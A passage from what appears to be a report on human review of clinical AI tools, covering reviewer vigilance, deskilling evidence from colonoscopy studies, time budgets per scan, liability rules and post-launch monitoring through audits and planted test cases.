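6. **A question when the reader and the AI disagree about a serious finding.** The reader can keep the first answer, change it or ask a colleague, and each choice takes one click, so agreeing with the AI is no easier than overruling it. Asking about every disagreement would interrupt nearly a third of readings. The colleague option is there because the veterinary radiologists who judged first were less likely to seek a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.
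7. **An empty report.** *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes the opposite approach, in which radiologists paste in the AI's draft and edit it. That saves typing, but the reader then has to notice what the draft left out.

A suspected collapsed lung should be an exception, because waiting could be dangerous. The software should send an alert at once, even though the reader will then know the AI's finding, and the hospital should record that the reading was not independent. There is less reason to make this exception for suspected cancer. In the chest X-ray trial, the median time to an urgent cancer referral was 14 days when AI prioritised the scans and 15 when it did not.

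The hospital can test the design on a set of X-rays with known AI errors. Some readers would use the full screen, while others would read the same X-rays on a version that shows the AI's marks from the start. If both groups catch the same number of errors and keep the same number of correct findings, the first two steps are not improving the check, and the hospital should reconsider whether the unaided record alone justifies the extra click.

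## Giving reviewers the time, skill and authority to disagree

That screen will help only if the reader has a few seconds to use it, can still find a nodule unaided and does not expect to be blamed for overruling the software. A hospital controls these conditions more through its rotas, training and rules about blame than through software.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and AHRQ warns that it can affect clinicians who review the output of an AI that is rarely wrong.

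Vigilance may not decline in everyone who searches for rare things. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, looked for a decline in 360 readers who examined mammograms from about 1.07 million women in England. After 200 women without a 20-minute break, readers found the same share of cancers as at the start. The share of women they recalled fell from 4.66% to 3.24% over the same stretch, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. In part of the study, the two readers worked through each batch in opposite orders and both showed this pattern, so easier cases at the end cannot explain it.

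These readers chose their own breaks and had no AI. A similar Norwegian study did find a small fall in cancers detected, about 5% over the first 100 cases. Still, tiredness within a session seems to have little effect on experts' accuracy when they can stop when they like.

Rarity is a bigger problem, because reviewers tend to miss more of what they seldom see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 US radiologists over nine months, so that about 1% of the scans they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work.

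The laboratory differed from the clinic in more than the number of cancers, but simpler experiments also suggest that people miss more targets when targets are rarer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

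AI that sorts scans could make this worse. In the earlier screening example, one unflagged scan in 1,500 was a missed case. A reader who knows a scan is unflagged is looking for something far rarer than the targets in any of these experiments. At 36 seconds a scan, the median in Taylor-Phillips's study, that reader would spend about 15 hours on unflagged scans for each case the tool had missed.

False marks also become harder to catch as a tool improves. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched for target letters while a mock AI drew boxes to help them. The more accurate the boxes were, the more often people accepted a box around the wrong letter, apparently because they had stopped reading the letters inside. Total errors still fell because there were fewer wrong boxes.

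Researchers have found few ways to stop people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones, but they also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Planted cases are a good way to measure reviewers' performance, but hospitals should not expect them to keep reviewers alert.

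### How many seconds a list leaves

In NHS breast screening, readers usually work through batches of 30 to 50 women without a break, at about two women a minute, according to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found a median of 36 seconds per woman but a mean of 69, because a minority of cases take much longer. A manager who based a rota on the median would allow 24 minutes for a batch of 40, but readers would need 46 on average.

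The time a reader has for each case is the length of the session, minus interruptions, divided by the number of cases. Part of that time goes to writing the report. A radiologist who has four hours for 60 chest X-rays and loses half an hour to phone calls has 210 seconds for each X-ray. If the report takes 90 seconds, the radiologist has 120 seconds to look at the images.

Suppose the hospital buys software that marks possible nodules and fills in measurements. It saves 60 seconds on each report, but checking its marks takes 20. Whether reviewers have time to check them depends on how many reports they are assigned.

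| Seconds per X-ray | No AI, 60 X-rays | AI, 60 X-rays | AI, 84 X-rays | AI, 100 X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total available | 210 | 210 | 150 | 126 |
| Writing the report | 90 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Checking the AI's marks | – | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Left for the reader's own search | 120 | 160 | 100 | 76 |

If the list stays at its original length, the reader gains 40 seconds per X-ray to search for what the software missed. If it grows to 84, the whole 60-second saving goes to extra X-rays, and the reader's own search shrinks by 20 seconds because checking the software's marks also takes time. A manager who overlooks that checking would think the search time was unchanged. The longest list that preserves the original 120-second search is 74 X-rays.

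A hospital can use part of the time that AI saves to give reviewers longer on each scan. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI support cut the number of readings by 44%. At an average of 69 seconds per reading, a service could use half of that saving to add about 27 seconds to each remaining reading and still free 22% of its readers' time. This would make sense where one person now reads scans that two people used to read. The hospital should set the maximum length of a reading list in its plan before it buys the tool, because any time not reserved for review will be used to reduce the waiting list.

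More time does not guarantee a better check, however. Planted errors misled the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial even though they had over 12 minutes for each case.

### Two colonoscopy studies of deskilling

Even with plenty of time, a reviewer whose skills have faded may miss what the AI missed. The best-known evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. Software can mark possible polyps on the screen, as it does at VA. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

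In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. Zhou (2025) summarises the study for the American College of Gastroenterology in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

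A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such fall when it followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies, so the conflicting results do not come from rival groups of researchers.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
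| Doctors | 19, each with over 2,000 colonoscopies | 6 with over 1,000 colonoscopies and 7 with 100 to 1,000 |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| AI use during the "after" period | Continued in other patients | Stopped |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, as judged by the doctor |
| Experienced doctors | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% |
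| Less experienced doctors | None took part | 31.9% to 36.3% |

Critics of the Polish study have several explanations other than lost skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. The study did not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test this. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

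*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects further objections, including differences between the patients in the two periods. One recorded difference is that women made up 62% of patients before AI and 55% after. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so this change should have raised the detection rate, but unrecorded differences could still have lowered it.

The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. The fall was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval only just included no change, so the lack of significance is weak evidence against a loss of skill. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, which is more reassuring, although these were too rare for a precise comparison.

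The Norwegian study found no significant change, but it could have missed a real decline, especially among the less experienced doctors. A rough calculation that treats each colonoscopy as independent suggests the study had about a 90% chance of detecting a six-point fall among the experienced doctors, but only about a 60% chance among the less experienced. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. The less experienced doctors had also gained about 17 months of practice since the first phase, and ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling.

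Even for the experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a small rise. The Polish confidence interval ranges from a fall of 1.6 points to a fall of 10.5 points. A true fall of two to five points would fit both studies.

The difference in timing may matter most. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. That would do little to help a hospital that intends to keep its AI, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones whenever the software failed or could not process a patient.

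The experienced doctors in the Norwegian study may also never have relied on AI, since it did not raise their detection rate while they were using it. The study counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, whereas one of the colonoscopy trials that Sánchez reviews found that AI helped mostly with smaller growths. The Norwegian results therefore would not show whether doctors had stopped looking carefully for the smallest polyps.

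An eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is on, which suggests how AI could change their habits. Levartovsky and Kopylov interpret this as doctors waiting for the software's marks instead of searching. Their letter was published alongside one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that proper trials should come next.

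AI might teach beginners good habits. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the other group in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel. But each group had only three doctors, so the AI-trained ones may have been more careful to begin with.

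Hospitals should treat deskilling as a real possibility, though the size of the effect is unknown. They should record their doctors' performance before introducing AI rather than wait for certainty, because otherwise they will have nothing to compare later performance with.

### Keeping the skill

The most common proposal is for clinicians to work regularly with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend doing this with patients or in simulation, and auditing performance separately with and without AI. They consider some loss of skill acceptable, because clinicians can focus on other things when a tool reliably takes over part of a task. The loss becomes unsafe only if nobody keeps the skills needed when the tool fails or gives misleading results.

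The Polish study gives some reason to doubt this proposal. After the AI was introduced, doctors still performed 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it. If deskilling caused the fall in detection, working unaided nearly half the time did not prevent it. Unaided sessions may work only when doctors treat them as practice and find out how well they did. Nobody has established how many sessions are enough.

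Switching off the AI may also harm patients. Zhou describes a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. If those figures applied to a hospital that switched off its AI one day in ten, doctors there would miss adenomas in about eight more patients per 1,000. The difference may be smaller in practice, or zero. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried the same software as the Norwegians, found no improvement and stopped using it.

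For scans, a hospital can avoid this choice by having readers record an answer before they see the AI's marks. Readers then practise unaided on every case, and the patient still benefits from the software. This is harder in colonoscopy because the camera keeps moving, so recorded videos with known polyps are a safer way to practise.

Doctors also need to know their own results, but individual figures are noisy. If a doctor finds adenomas in 30% of 200 colonoscopies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 36%. Detecting a fall from 30% to 24% in one doctor, with 80% power, would take roughly 850 colonoscopies before the change and 850 after it. The rate for one of the experienced Norwegian doctors fell from 36.1% to 28.5% over several hundred procedures, which could easily be chance. It would therefore be unfair to discipline someone over a single bad quarter. A department should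 look for trends across the whole team, and give individuals quicker feedback from test videos and inspection times.

Training programmes have begun to cover these problems. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, sets out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. Doctors should be competent in ordinary endoscopy before they use AI, understand its basic concepts and practise with approved systems. The curriculum includes warnings about both automation bias and algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen the software make a mistake start to ignore its correct advice. It also recommends that departments track measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after introducing AI.

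The curriculum rests on expert opinion because its authors found no prospective studies with which to grade the evidence. They make no recommendation on whether trainees should start with AI or learn without it first, though this decision probably has the longest-lasting effects. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, uses "never-skilling" to describe doctors relying on AI before they have learned to manage without it. Until there is better evidence, a cautious department could have trainees pass a test without AI before they use it unsupervised, and repeat the test every year.

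A hospital should apply the same thinking to written work. AHRQ notes that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. A doctor who lets a scribe write every note may therefore remember less about the patient and be less likely to notice errors in the note.

### Who may overrule, pause or withdraw a tool

Authority has to exist at several levels. The clinician reviewing a case should be able to reject an output without anyone's approval. If the senior clinician on duty can pause the whole tool, all staff need to know how to reach that person. The group that oversees the hospital's AI should decide whether to change the threshold or withdraw the tool permanently, since those decisions need evidence from more than one case.

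A trust that uses its regional network's software under a shared contract may have no power to change it, but must still be able to switch it off locally. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 26 will also require European hospitals to suspend use of a system and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it puts health or safety at risk even when staff follow the instructions.

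Formal authority to disagree is of little use if exercising it takes as much work as it did for the thyroid specialist, who had to write a justification for overriding a flag. When reviewers have 76 seconds for each X-ray, writing even a short justification uses up the time for the next one.

Allan Tucker, another AI professor quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, also thinks experts could agree with the AI because they fear having to defend an override. According to the transplant society's paper, AI advice can also appear more objective than a clinician's own judgement, even when that judgement is better.

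*Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* covers four surveys in which 132 of 275 clinicians raised concerns about accountability when AI causes a misdiagnosis, although the share ranged from 12% in one survey to 85% in another. *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption* reports that health workers in Wales wanted to know how far they would be liable for an AI's mistakes. Patients and clinicians there wanted staff to be free to reject AI advice, but some feared that staff would do so without good reason.

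A hospital should examine agreements and disagreements equally. If it asks for a reason every time a reviewer overrules the AI, it should also ask for one in a sample of cases where reviewers accept a serious finding. It should not set targets for how often reviewers agree or disagree, because a department with a target for agreement will meet it however good or bad the tool is.

### Who is liable when a reviewed output harms a patient

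Doctors tend to assume that they will be held responsible when care involving AI goes wrong. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of junior doctors said that the clinician alone is responsible. Another 48% said the clinician shares responsibility with the hospital, the developer or both, and none said the developer alone is responsible.

Clinicians in public systems usually do not pay compensation for negligence themselves. In England, an NHS trust is legally responsible for its employees' negligence at work, and a state-backed scheme run by NHS Resolution covers the compensation. To win a claim, a patient generally has to show that the care fell below what a responsible body of doctors would accept, and that this caused the harm. The same test applies when doctors use AI, but it raises new questions about what responsible doctors do, such as how long they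 spend checking an AI flag before dismissing it.

NHS indemnity covers a doctor's financial liability but little else. A doctor who signed a wrong report may still face an internal investigation, an inquest or a complaint to the General Medical Council, which can end a career. The trust may be able to recover some of its costs from the software supplier, but that depends heavily on the contract, so those negotiating it need to agree who pays before anyone is hurt.

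US veterans cannot normally sue the VA doctor or nurse who treated them. They claim against the federal government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, first through VA and then, if necessary, in federal court. A judge decides the case without a jury, using the malpractice law of the state where the care took place. If VA pays a claim and its reviewers find that the care was substandard, it can still report the clinician to a national database that future employers check. The Act does not cover independent contractors, so a private radiologist who reads scans for VA may need separate insurance.

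The Federal Tort Claims Act also excludes claims about discretionary policy choices. A veteran's claim that VA should never have introduced an AI tool may therefore be excluded, while a claim that a doctor failed to check the tool's output is an ordinary malpractice claim. This could steer cases towards the reviewer's decision, even though the reviewer has the least control over the tool.

The EU has made it easier to claim against the maker. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. Patients have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows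 that it was likely.

The directive also keeps the maker fully liable to the patient when a defect and a clinician's mistake both contributed to the harm, although the maker may try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. A hospital can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. Tools already in use generally stay under the old rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The directive does not apply in Great Britain.

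None of these systems deals well with an ordinary mistake. A tool that misses 6% of collapsed lungs, the rate given in its instructions, is not obviously defective. If most competent readers would have missed the same collapsed lung in the time they had, the reader was probably not negligent either. The patient could be badly harmed and have no claim against anyone. A lawyer seeking compensation for that patient therefore has a strong reason to argue that the reader should have caught it.

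In its 2025 statement, *The legal and ethical framework for AI in gastrointestinal endoscopy*, the World Endoscopy Organization asks medical societies to write guidelines on liability for diagnoses made with AI. Until they do, a hospital can at least tell its staff in writing who will defend them against a liability claim, and confirm that their cover is the same whether they follow the AI or overrule it.

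### Blame without control

A nominal reviewer can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

In the case of the reader with 76 seconds for each X-ray, a regional panel chose the software, its maker set the threshold and a manager set the length of the list. If the software leaves a tumour unmarked and the reader misses it too, only the reader's name is on the report. An investigation that looks no further than who signed the report will conclude that the reader should have been more careful. The hospital might then order more training and leave the list at 100 X-rays.

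The objection to this argument is that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people made fewer automation-bias errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. If reviewers knew that the hospital or the maker would take the blame, some would probably stop checking. Many patients also expect a doctor to answer for their care. One patient quoted in *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* said, "The AI is not responsible; that’s just a tool."

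The two arguments concern different kinds of responsibility. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people expect to explain their decision-making to someone whose opinion they do not already know. Punishing people for bad outcomes is less advisable, since they may respond by choosing whatever is easiest to defend, which for a reviewer of AI is often the AI's answer.

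A hospital can hold reviewers responsible for what they control, such as looking at the original image, recording an honest judgement and asking for help when unsure. Managers should be responsible for the length of the reviewers' worklist, and the oversight group for the choice of tool and its threshold. When something goes wrong, investigators should first establish how many seconds the reviewer had and whether colleagues would have caught the error, before considering whether the reviewer was careless.

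Hospitals also have a reputation to protect, and the public seems to judge them more harshly when AI is involved. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), by Choi, Kim and colleagues, describes two studies of how people respond when medical care injures a patient. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, participants held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was.

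The second study varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. In one version, the AI did the main task and the doctor had a limited role overseeing it. In another, the doctor reviewed the AI's output. In a third, the doctor made an independent assessment and combined it with the AI's advice. Participants blamed the hospital least in the third version and were less likely to say they would complain.

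Participants said what they would do, and someone whose own relative has been harmed may react differently. The results also cover only blame directed at the hospital, so they do not show whether participants excused everyone or moved the blame to the more involved doctor. Critics of nominal oversight worry about the second possibility.

The finding gives hospitals as much reason to claim that their clinicians form their own view as to make sure that they do. Cambridge Judge Business School suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. A hospital that does so should be able to produce the answer its clinician recorded in the disputed case before seeing the AI's.

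## Monitoring the tool and its reviewers in routine use

Initial tests show a hospital how well a tool and its reviewers work together, but a new scanner can later make the tool less accurate, and months of correct results can make the reviewers less careful. The hospital has to measure the tool and its reviewers separately. Otherwise, alert reviewers may correct so many of a failing tool's errors that nobody notices the decline, and careless reviewing may do no visible harm until the tool gets worse.

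### Drift and software updates

Drift is a change in patients, equipment or clinical practice that makes a tool less accurate even though its software hasn't changed. In the London mammography trial, a threshold set on older images flagged more than twice as many women as the first human readers recalled. Smaller changes are harder to distinguish from chance. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in US hospitals, describes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose AUC was about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use but varied from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period.

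An update, by contrast, happens on a known date, if someone tells the hospital about it. The maker may retrain the software or change its threshold, and a company that runs an LLM on its own servers can change it without the hospital installing anything. In the US, the FDA can approve a maker's plan for future changes, so a new version may reach hospitals without a separate review. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals treat every update as a controlled change, with acceptance criteria set beforehand, documented approval and a way to return to the old version.

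The quickest check is to run the old and new versions on the same stored local scans. If they agree on 290 of 300, a radiologist needs to examine only the other ten to see what has changed. A few days in shadow mode can then show whether the new version also works with the hospital's live systems.

An update that improves the tool can still make reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. In experiments that Bansal and colleagues published in 2019, people learned when a simulated AI tended to fail. An update then made the AI more accurate overall but introduced errors in cases it had previously got right, and the people and AI together did worse. Reviewers therefore need notice of each update and examples of the new version's mistakes.

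### Tracking inputs, outputs and outcomes

The hospital should first count how many scans reach the tool. In Aberdeen, an IT fault kept the images of nearly 5,000 women from the AI. Comparing the number of scans taken with the number analysed each day would expose such a fault. The hospital should also track missing data and the mix of scanners. For outputs, it can track the share of patients flagged, the spread of scores and the time each result takes.

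These figures are useful because the true diagnosis is often confirmed late. According to *Validation is not enough*, a study of how clinical AI deteriorates after launch, confirming a sepsis diagnosis typically takes days to weeks. Hospitals can see missing data, delays, changes in the alert rate and the time clinicians take to respond to an alert much sooner.

The share of scans a tool flags normally varies from week to week. Suppose a chest X-ray tool flagged 10% of scans in shadow mode and now analyses 400 a week. If nothing has changed, the weekly share will fall between 7% and 13% in about 19 weeks out of 20. A hospital that investigated every week outside that range would have two or three false alarms a year. Widening the range to between 5.5% and 14.5% would reduce this to about one every six or seven years.

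The overall share of scans flagged can look normal even when there is a problem with one scanner. If a hospital has five equally busy scanners and replaces one, the share flagged on the new scanner could double from 10% to 20% while the overall share rose only to 12%, which is within the normal range. The problem would be visible in the new scanner's own figures, because chance alone would rarely take its share above 17% in a week of 80 scans.

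A tool with a steady flag rate could still be flagging the wrong patients, so the hospital also has to compare the tool's results with later diagnoses. The hospital usually holds those diagnoses, while the maker holds the technical data. Article 72 of the EU AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that the purchase contract specify which monitoring the maker does and which the hospital does.

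### Why the override rate misleads

The easiest measure of reviewers is the override rate, the share of outputs they reject. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review of 50 studies, found only four that reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates from 12% to 38%. Those rates alone cannot show which clinicians were checking well.

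Consider two departments that each use a tool on 10,000 scans. For the moment, assume that reviewers never reject a correct output.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's error rate | 2% | 5% |
| Errors the tool makes | 200 | 500 |
| Share of errors reviewers catch | 65% | 26% |
| Errors reviewers catch | 130 | 130 |
| Override rate | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Errors that get through | 70 | 370 |

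A manager looking at the override rate would see no difference, although more than five times as many errors get through in Department B. A change in the rate is equally ambiguous. If it halves, the tool may be making half as many mistakes, or the reviewers may be catching half as many. In practice, reviewers also reject some correct outputs, which raises the override rate without making anyone safer.

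The catch rate in this table includes errors on cases the reviewer would have got wrong anyway, so it will usually be lower than relative self-reliance. In the CORA experiment, physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the tool was wrong, a catch rate of 34%, although their relative self-reliance was 65%. A hospital needs the catch rate to estimate how many errors reach patients, and relative self-reliance to judge whether the tool is leading reviewers to abandon correct answers.

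### Re-reading a random sample

To tell Department A from Department B, the hospital has to find the errors that nobody caught. The most direct way is for a second clinician to re-read a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's output or the original report. A third clinician, who isn't told whose reading is whose, settles any disagreement.

This takes a lot of reading because errors are rare. At an error rate of 2%, reviewers would have to re-read about 5,000 scans to find 100 errors. That is almost a quarter of the annual total for a department that reads 400 scans a week. At two minutes a scan, the first re-reading alone would take 167 hours. If the original reviewers had caught 65 of those 100 errors, the true catch rate would probably be between 56% and 74%.

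A smaller sample is enough to detect a large difference. Re-reading 1,500 scans would find about 30 errors, which gives the estimated catch rate a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a catch rate of 65% from one of 26%, but not from one of 55%.

In an interview reported in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (Hall, 2026), Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, describes a cheaper method. An LLM extracts the findings from each radiologist's report and compares them with the AI's output. Radiologists then re-read some of the cases where the two agree and some where they disagree, and extrapolate the results to all the cases.

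Suppose reviewers in each department also wrongly reject 100 correct outputs. Each department would then have 230 disagreements and 9,770 agreements. It could re-read all the disagreements and a random 1,000 of the agreements, shuffled together so the re-reader can't tell them apart. In that sample of agreements, Department A would expect to find about seven errors that got through, and Department B about 38. Allowing for chance, the estimated catch rate would be between 48% and 83% in Department A and between 20% and 33% in Department B. This takes about 41 hours of reading instead of 167. The method depends on the LLM extracting the reports correctly, so staff should also check a sample of its extractions.

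Finding no errors in a sample does not rule out a low error rate. If a clinician re-reads 300 scans and finds no missed errors, the true rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. In a department that reads 400 scans a week, a 1% error rate would affect about 200 patients a year. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 re-readings without an error.

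Auditors who re-read scans from mostly healthy patients are as likely as any other reader to overlook a rare cancer. Including every case where the tool and its reviewer disagreed helps, because it makes abnormal scans more common in the audit sample.

An audit raises an ethical difficulty when a re-reader finds a missed tumour. The hospital must be ready to call the patient back, and should do the audit within days of the scan so that the finding can still change treatment. Auditing last year's scans will teach the hospital as much about its reviewers but help fewer patients.

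### Following patients to a diagnosis

A biopsy or a later admission can show whether the tool or its reviewer was right without relying on another clinician's opinion of the same image. A missed collapsed lung usually becomes obvious within days, but a missed breast cancer may take three years to appear. Outcomes can therefore confirm how a tool has performed, but they often arrive too late for a hospital to rely on them when deciding whether to stop using it.

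They are also incomplete, especially for patients whom both the AI and the reader cleared. Linking the hospital's records to a cancer registry helps find those diagnosed elsewhere, but it requires sharing sensitive data. The hospital should count the patients it cannot trace, because they may differ from the rest.

To tell from patient outcomes whether the tool or the reader made an error, a hospital needs to have kept the AI's output, the reader's first answer and the final report. If a patient is later diagnosed with cancer, these records can show that the tool missed the tumour and the reader never saw it, or that the reader saw it but changed a correct answer. Without all three, the hospital knows only that the tool and the reader together failed.

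Hospitals cannot rely on makers to supply this evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only three had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions.

### Placing test cases in the worklist

A hospital can test whether readers catch AI errors without waiting for real ones, which are rare. It can add scans with known answers to the normal worklist, as Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did with mammograms, and attach wrong AI outputs to some of them. The added scans look like ordinary cases to the reader, and the hospital records which errors the reader catches.

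Suppose a department adds one scan with a wrong AI output and one with a correct output for every 100 real scans. This would add only 2% to the reading. At 400 real scans a week, the department would test its readers on 100 wrong outputs in about six months. If five readers shared the work equally, each would see about 20. That is too few to judge an individual, because a reader who caught 13 of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 44% to 86%.

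Most of the work is in preparing the set of scans. Someone has to choose real errors made by the tool, confirm the correct diagnosis, remove the patients' identities and make each scan look current. The set should include tumours that the tool left unmarked as well as false marks. The software must also be able to display stored outputs, since an updated version may no longer make the same mistakes.

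Even a carefully chosen set of test cases will probably make reviewers look better than they are. It includes only errors that somebody eventually noticed, so it leaves out the ones that were hardest to see. Test cases are therefore better for comparing one month with the next than for estimating how many errors reach patients, which the audit can do.

Secret testing also raises ethical problems. A test report could enter a real patient's record, or a reader could phone a ward about an emergency that does not exist. The system should reveal the test as soon as the reader signs the report or tries to contact anyone, and block the report from going further. Testing should pause when the department is dangerously busy, although it will then miss the conditions in which reviewers are most likely to fail.

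Staff should know that the hospital uses test cases, but not when they will appear. They should see the correct answer as soon as they finish each test case, and know that the results will not lead to discipline. If staff worry about being caught out, they may spend extra time on any scan that looks unusual, and patients further down the list would wait longer.

### How many hospitals monitor

Monitoring after launch is still patchy. In a national sample of US hospitals cited in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% monitored their AI in 2024, and most of those hospitals did not check continuously for drift.

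Monitoring the human check seems to be even rarer. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the tool after launch, so they give hospitals no model to follow. The finding doesn't establish Yesil's conclusion that human oversight disappears once software goes live, because the studies may have left out monitoring that hospitals did, and clinicians may have kept reviewing individual outputs.

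Evans (2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing and evaluating decision-support software and found no suggestion to involve health professionals in monitoring after launch. Clinicians are often the first to see a tool start making errors, such as marking ribs as nodules, so leaving them out loses an early warning.

Even projects that monitor their tools may not measure the accuracy or completeness of the output. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an ambient-scribe trial with 20 clinicians and 8,527 visits that tracked documentation time and burnout but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. The paper's own project, an AI agent built into the patient record, combined technical checks with continuous feedback from clinicians. Feedback can reveal errors that clinicians notice, but finding the others requires an audit.

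*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how one NHS trust introduced a fracture-detection tool. The trust examined cases where clinicians and the tool disagreed, and made changes in short cycles of testing and review. It turned the recurring problems into a checklist for later projects, which it has since used with chest AI. Disagreements are a sensible place to start, but they exclude every fracture that the tool and the clinician both missed.

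Breast screening already has more of the systems needed for this monitoring. NHS services trace interval cancers and review the earlier mammograms, and readers assess sets of difficult test mammograms through a national scheme called PERFORMS. A service that adopts AI could add the AI's output to both the reviews and the tests. Reviewers of an interval cancer would record whether the AI had marked it on the earlier mammograms, and some test mammograms would include an incorrect AI mark.

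### Recognising and labelling an incident

An AI-related incident can look like an ordinary human mistake. If a tool leaves a tumour unmarked and the radiologist also misses it, a colleague will probably report only a missed diagnosis. The veterans' reporting system had no category for marking such incidents as AI-related.

Adding a tick box for AI to the incident form helps only when the person reporting knows that AI was involved. Automatically matching each incident with the hospital's log of AI outputs, by patient and date, is more reliable because it shows the safety team that a tool analysed the scan even if nobody mentioned it. For chat tools, this requires labelling every note that AI helped write.

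AI will have analysed many scans without contributing to the incident, so the label needs more detail than "AI involved". A safety officer could record what the tool did and what the reviewer did as two separate entries:

- **The tool** gave a wrong output, gave a correct output, gave no output, or gave an output that reached the wrong place or arrived too late.
- **The reviewer** accepted the output, rejected it, never saw it, or had no chance to act on it.

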